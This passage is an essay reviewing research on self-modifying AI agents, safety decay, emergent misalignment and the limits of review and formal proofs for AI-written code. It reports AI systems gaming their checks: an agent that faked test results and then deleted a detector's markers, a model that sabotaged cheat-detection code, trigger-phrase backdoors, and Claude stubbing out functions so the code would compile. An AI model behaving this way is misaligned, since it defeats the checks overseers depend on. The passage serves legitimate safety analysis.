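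The small programs Lu used to test a repair agent show how much fixed limits on editing can guarantee. In the smallest, four yes-or-no inputs feed two gates, which feed a third. The agent may set each of the first two gates to AND, OR or XOR, but the third must stay AND. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the second gate receives two zeros and outputs 0 whichever type it is, so the final output is also 0. No series of permitted edits can change that, however good the agent becomes at searching. If the agent may also change the third gate to OR, the output can become 1. In a version with eight inputs, letting the agent edit every gate raises the number of different functions it can produce from 81 to 2,187.

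Lu proves a more general result. Suppose an agent's successor works under a checker that accepts no new kinds of evidence, and its permissions stay within the most generous ones available to the old agent. Then the successor can complete only tasks that the old agent could in principle have completed. Anyone who wants to keep the successor within those limits can monitor its permissions and the checker without monitoring how it searches. The limits may still be far too wide. For example, an agent with permission to send email may never have written a convincing fraudulent message, but its successor could learn to write one without any new permissions.

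Bukatin reported in 2024 finding almost nothing about invariants in self-modifying systems, apart from MIRI's work and one little-cited paper from 1995. Research on self-modifying machine code already existed, but it assumes that somebody can state the invariant at the start. Bukatin expects this assumption to fail for advanced AI. He thinks people and AI systems will have to discover the right invariants gradually, and that the systems will satisfy them only approximately. He may well be right about human values, but letting a system help revise its own invariant gives up much of what made the earlier proofs work, because they relied on an invariant the system could not change.

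### Agents that edit their own code

Language-model agents have been modifying themselves in experiments since 2023. An early one, the Self-Taught Optimizer, was a program that called a language model to improve other programs, and its makers applied it to its own code. Bukatin notes that it got worse with each round when the model was GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 it improved, but by less each round, and levelled off after a few.

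Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same unchanging language model, and adds to the archive in four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent receives records of tasks that it failed, and a language model suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
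4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had, for example, improved their own editing tools and started to produce several solutions and choose among them.

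In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the same process to make the agents more honest. Some agents had claimed to run tests they had not run, and had made up the results. The researchers built a detector that relied on markers in the records of genuine tool use, and told the agents not to tamper with them. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change.

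This is to be expected when a system can modify the check meant to constrain it. The instruction not to touch the markers was only a request, and the agent could edit the code that produced them. If a separate program that the agent could not alter had produced the markers, this trick would have failed. The agent might still have found another, such as running a trivial test and describing it as thorough.

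The table includes several later systems that Pu and colleagues compare, and adds the Darwin Gödel Machine. The last column shows whether the researchers isolated the effect of changing the part that makes the improvements, which they can do by repeating the run with that part fixed.

| System | What it changes | Length of run | Improver's effect isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code | 80 rounds | Yes |
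| SICA (2025) | Its own code, prompts and tools | 15 edits | No |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Its own code, including the part that proposes changes | 100 rounds of search | Yes |
| MASS (2026) | Workflows and weights | 2 cycles | No |
| Evo² (2026) | Instructions and tools, and the weights of the model that proposes changes | Not reported | Partly |

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent, at a cost of about $7,000. Robotics is further behind. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found no study that had isolated a gain from a physical robot improving its own improvement process.

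All these results concern ability. An agent can double its score on programming tasks while becoming more or less willing to write a virus, and the score does not measure that willingness.

### Safety before and after

In a 2025 study of what they called "misevolution", Shuai Shao and colleagues examined agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows, and found that safety could decline in all four cases without anyone attacking the agent. One coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, stored experience from its past tasks and consulted it later. Once it had these memories, its refusal rate on a set of harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

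The agent's weights had not changed, so its earlier safety training remained. A likely explanation is that a record of successful tasks contains many examples of doing what people ask and few of refusing. Pu and colleagues describe a later experiment that fits this explanation. Agents became more likely to take unsafe actions after experience of completing harmless tasks, while experience of refusing made them safer but also more likely to reject legitimate requests.

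Changing a model's weights to teach it one behaviour can unexpectedly change others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they asked the model eight selected questions on unrelated subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They called this "emergent misalignment".

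The flawed code alone does not explain the misalignment, which almost disappeared when users in the training examples said they needed the code for a computer security class. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase, and it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present. A gate that tested this model before and after the update would have missed the misalignment unless its tests included the phrase.

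Follow-up studies found the effect in other settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, among other things, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They saw some misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters.

A November 2025 study from Anthropic is closer to the situation of a self-improving agent. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways they had not trained. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. The researchers had made the cheats easy to find, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.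 But it suggests that a gate made of tests carries a second risk, which is that an agent that learns to cheat on the tests may also change in other ways and go on to weaken the next gate.

### Flaws that last

A self-modifying system can pass on a flaw to its successors as reliably as an improvement. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, in which the agent's practice tasks included websites with self-signed security certificates. A program that checks certificates properly will reject these. To complete the tasks, the part of the system that proposes changes added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. They still did so after further evolution on clean tasks.

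The instruction did not lower the score on the clean tasks, so those tasks probably did nothing to remove it. Selection can remove only faults that affect the score. If the owners had included a test that failed any program that accepted a forged certificate, versions with the instruction would have been at a disadvantage, but somebody would have had to suspect the problem first.

A system that can revise its own tests creates a further difficulty. In another study that Pu and colleagues cite, an agent's skills and the methods for evaluating them developed together. When the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, one measure of report quality eventually passed almost everything, while a separate score for the agent's skills rose.

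A checker can become unreliable even if nobody alters it. Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check on a robot's grasp can miss what its sensors don't detect, and that training may then reinforce the mistake. Suppose a robot saves a camera-based checker when half of its 1,000 practice grasps are good. The checker passes 95 per cent of the good grasps (475) and 5 per cent of the bad ones (25), so 5 per cent of the grasps it passes are bad. The robot then trains on the checker's results and learns to rest its gripper against an object, which looks like holding it. In a later set of 1,000 attempts, only 100 are real grasps and the other 900 are touches. The same checker, with its code unchanged, passes 95 of the grasps and 720 of the touches, so about 88 per cent of the attempts it passes are bad.

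A proof checker doesn't become unreliable in this way, because its rules apply to every possible proof. A learned checker is reliable only for cases like the ones it learned from, and self-improvement keeps producing new kinds of cases. Keeping the checker out of the system's reach is therefore necessary but not enough. Its owners also have to retest it on the latest version's behaviour, checking its verdicts against judgements from another source.

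### Properties that lasted or came back

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. They also found patterns in the model's internal activations that were linked to the misalignment, which developers could use to detect it early.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more mixed results. Ordinary safety training on conversations made their model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped most. The model still learned to cheat, but the habit mostly did not spread to other kinds of behaviour. This method is useful, but a developer who relies on it has to know that the tests can be gamed.

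When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent. Deleting the memories would presumably restore the original behaviour, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned from them. Developers can usually reverse changes to a digital agent by going back to a saved copy. Luo and colleagues point out that this helps less with a robot, because restoring its software doesn't repair whatever it has broken.

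Abilities can also persist. Pu and colleagues report that models kept more of their earlier skills through a series of updates when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate examples. Some systems also reject any update that makes them fail a task they could do before. The same rule could protect a safety property if the tests for it covered the cases that matter.

In the successful repairs, the researchers already knew what was wrong and could measure it. The certificate flaw survived evolution on tasks that did not test for it, and a model that misbehaves only when given a trigger phrase can pass every test that leaves the phrase out. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging for known faults but much less so for unknown ones.

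### Long runs with a changing improver

No published experiment described here has tracked safety over many rounds in which the system also revises its own improvement procedure. The misevolution study measured safety, but people supplied the improvement methods. Hyperagents revised its own method, but the main experiments measured performance. Roesner and Kohno's test comes closest, but it tracked only one flaw, which they had deliberately provoked. Pu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety requirements persist when a language-model system revises its improver and reuses it over long periods.

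A convincing experiment would start two copies of the same agent with equal resources and let only one revise its improvement procedure. After every round, the researchers would give both copies safety tests that neither could read or alter, including some new ones each time. Pu and colleagues recommend such paired comparisons because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in behaviour came from the revised procedure or from something the agent had already inherited.

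The run would also have to be long, because small risks compound. If an agent kept a property through 100 successive changes, about as many rounds as Hyperagents ran, the risk of losing it could still be as high as 3 per cent per change. At that rate, half of all such agents would lose it within 23 changes. Researchers could observe more changes by running many copies, but this would help only if later changes were no riskier than early ones, which is uncertain when the improver is changing too.

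## Whether checking can keep pace with AI-written changes

When every change must pass a check before it is accepted, AI can write changes too fast for checking to work only if people become unwilling to wait. How soon that happens depends on how fast AI produces changes and how fast people and machines can check them. Both rates have risen a great deal since 2025.

### How fast AI writes software

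Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. All these figures come from the company itself.

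Research is harder to measure. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. Their average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models do less well at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggested next step to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude carries out experiments very fast, but the evidence that it can direct them is much weaker.

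### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most striking case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), about 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May, at a cost of around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. This is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports the claim that the new version is in wide use.

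At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 260 reviewers would have had to work at once to keep up, and one reviewer would have needed about 420 working days for the million lines that the port finally added. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied mainly on other checks:

- the Rust compiler, which at one stage reported about 16,000 errors for Claude to fix;
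- at least two further copies of Claude for each piece of work, which saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong;
- Bun's existing tests, which ran over 60,000 tests and 1.3 million separate comparisons on Linux, with none skipped or deleted.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the expression inside an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs. The Rust assertion that replaced it disappears from the released version, along with any code inside it. One such assertion contained a step that added a file to a list, so the released version failed even though the developers' test version worked. A person or model reviewing two nearly identical lines can easily miss such a difference.

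Nineteen faults in half a million lines is a good result, if few others remain. But this change was unusually easy to check. The new program could be compared with the old one, as a just-in-time compiler's output can be compared with the original code, and people had spent years writing the tests. When an AI adds a new ability to itself, there is no earlier version of that ability to compare it with, and no such set of tests.

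### What happens to human review

Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI reduces the writing time to nothing, the team can work at most five times as fast, because each change still takes an hour to review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude review every proposed change too, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

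*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. Because other things changed in the same months, the study's most cautious main estimate attributes a rise of about 46 per cent to AI.

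The company's number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. On those figures, the number that went through without any written human comment roughly quadrupled.

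The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. These measures would also miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human review generally fell as signs of AI use increased. Changes written with AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that the gap has more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code.

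The critics are therefore right about speed when people do the reviewing. To meet a productivity target, the company chose within a year to accept changes faster than people could read them.

### How fast AI writes proofs

Proofs could reduce the reviewers' work if AI can write them too. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) by giving language models a formal specification and asking for a program and a proof that the program meets it. They used Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. Models usually had five attempts at each task.

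| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the routine reasoning, whereas Lean requires a more explicit proof. In Verus, the model must also handle details such as numbers that grow too large for the memory set aside for them. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only the proofs, the best score had risen from 68 to 89 per cent in little over a year.

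*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) presents a harder test of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 98 per cent of them on the first attempt but a valid proof for only 14 per cent.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the VeriContest programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. By October, three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, later proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

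The jump from 14 to 100 per cent exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had only one attempt, while each agent had up to three hours and 40 official checks, and could run Lean without limit between checks. Serbanuta and colleagues also make the verifier they were testing. But part of the gain came from better models. In a smaller trial with the same rules for both models, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it tried, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved at least eight out of ten at every setting.

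Contest programs are short, so these rates don't apply to large software. The agents that verified the xv6 teaching kernel covered about 65 lines a day, including the time spent building their tools. The Bun port translated almost 49,000 lines a day, about 750 times as many. At the xv6 rate, verifying the 780,000 lines of Rust in the new Bun would take more than 30 years, though more agents working in parallel would shorten that. Researchers have also started to measure proof-writing on ordinary software. *P³* (2026) introduces a test based on GitHub libraries, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes a test in which models complete and repair proofs inside an existing project.

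### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Nobody needs to read those 1,325 proofs, because Lean's kernel has checked them. The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, and is unrelated to an operating-system kernel. One of its rules in effect allows a proof that has established "A" and "if A then B" to conclude B. To check such a step, the kernel only has to confirm that the first statement matches the "if" part of the second.

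The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so people have to know which ones a proof uses. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, the first says that two statements which imply each other are equal, the second that one can pick an object from any collection known not to be empty, and the third that one can treat equivalent things as the same. Mathematicians use all three routinely. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets a user postpone a proof by assuming whatever remains to be shown. Lean lists it among the axioms, so a proof that depends on it is easy to spot.

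Bursuc and colleagues describe other shortcuts that their software has to block. A model can insert the assumption "false", from which any statement follows, or replace the requirement with "true", which every program meets. Serbanuta and colleagues guarded against the second trick by rejecting any submission that changed even one character of the theorem. They then checked every accepted proof again in a fresh copy of the project.

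The kernel can have bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Such a bug might let someone prove a false statement. Human users rarely run into one by accident, but an AI that gains from having its proofs accepted might search for one. A second, separately written checker makes this much harder, because a false proof would have to get past both. The two might still share a mistake, as separately written programs often do.

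The translation is a larger risk in this case. The theorems are about Lean versions of the programs, so if the translator changed a program's meaning, the proof would be valid but would describe a different program. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust originals. This is good evidence that the translator preserves meaning, but they did not run the translations of about 900 other programs.

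### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Even with a perfect checker and translator, somebody has to make sure that the theorem states what people want. Suppose a company asks an AI for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof. The company's specification says that the output must be in ascending order:

*for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].*

The AI submits a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements that could be out of order, so the proof that the output is sorted takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

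The company could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a list of zeros would pass. It could also require every number in the output to appear somewhere in the input, but the AI could repeat the first number. Here is what each version would allow for the input 3, 1, 2, 1:

| Specification | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | (empty list) |
| In ascending order, same length | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
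| In ascending order, same length, only numbers from the input | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| In ascending order, each number as often as in the input | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The last version works. The clause that repairs the specification is:

*for every number v, v occurs as many times in the output as in the input.*

In Dafny this is "multiset(output) == multiset(input)", where a multiset records how often each value occurs. This condition makes the length requirement unnecessary and leaves only one possible output for each input, so a routine that returns a wrong answer cannot satisfy the specification.

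The specification still doesn't mention time. A routine could satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one, which for 20 different numbers means up to 2.4 billion billion attempts. *AxDafny* (2026), a system that writes Dafny programs with proofs, had a similar problem. It produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When its developers converted these into Python and ran the contest's tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Python's slowness may account for some of the failures, but the proofs did not guarantee anything about speed.

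A real equivalent of the empty list appeared in the Bun port. When Sumner asked for all of the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled. He changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

Experts have trouble spotting such gaps too. An AI agent wrote most of the VeriContest specifications, and human experts reviewed them for completeness. Xie and colleagues then turned 85 per cent of the specifications into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete specifications, about 7 per cent of those tested. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if it is absent. Its specification accepted the answer "−9, −8" because it lacked a condition ruling out other negative numbers, and adding that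 condition fixed it.

Bursuc and colleagues examined a random sample of successful programs by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. All of these programs had passed the proof checker. Serbanuta and colleagues found no such errors when they restated the VeriContest specifications for Lean. However, their task was easier because the specifications were already formal, and an AI agent reviewed most of the 349 cases that the tests could not settle.

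Writing a specification from an English description is harder. GPT-5.5 managed it for 57 per cent of the VeriContest problems. If a system with that success rate could write correct code for nearly every problem and prove all of it, it would still get the specification, code and proof all right only about 56 per cent of the time, and almost every failure would come from the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues supplied the specifications, so their result doesn't show whether newer models write better ones.

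A proof checker cannot close this gap, because it compares a program only with a statement, not with what the customer meant. Xie and colleagues showed that wrong answers make good tests, but somebody has to know that the answers are wrong. People can also read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. In VeriContest, the longest proof has 1,769 lines and the longest specification has 220. But 220 lines is a lot to read for one contest problem, and a company that wants new features every week also needs new specifications every week.

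### Where faster proofs help

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people care about from the specification, the specification from the program, and the program from what happens in reality. Faster proving helps mainly with the step from the specification to the program, so its value depends on how much of the difficulty lies in that step.

People can spend a week making sure they have correctly stated the bank program's requirement that "the total stays the same", and then use that statement for years. Each rewrite of the program needs only a new proof. The three agents that worked on VeriContest produced 38 proofs an hour between them. At that rate, about 55 agents could have supplied one proof for each of the 695 changes that Claude recorded in the busiest hour of the Bun port, which had about 64 copies of Claude writing code. Proofs about changes to a large program would be much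 harder than proofs about contest problems, but the comparison suggests that machine checking won't necessarily fall behind just because machines write the code.

Rust's memory checks already work this way on a large scale, and they cover all of the new Bun except the roughly 4 per cent marked as unsafe. Most of the 19 faults in the port concerned Bun's intended behaviour, which nobody has fully specified.

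Faster proving could also make it practical to verify the ordinary software around an AI, such as its gate, because the same specifications could be reused when the code changes. Omohundro argued in 2024 that AI would soon make verified software quick and cheap to produce, and results since then mostly support him for programs like these.

Fast proofs help much less with the AI's weights. A developer who retrains a model every week and wants it to stay honest has no formula for honesty to give the prover, so the speed of the proof doesn't matter. The developer could use a formula that only approximates honesty, but then the AI's speed becomes a danger, because a system that searches quickly for proofs can also search quickly for weights that satisfy the formula without making the model honest.
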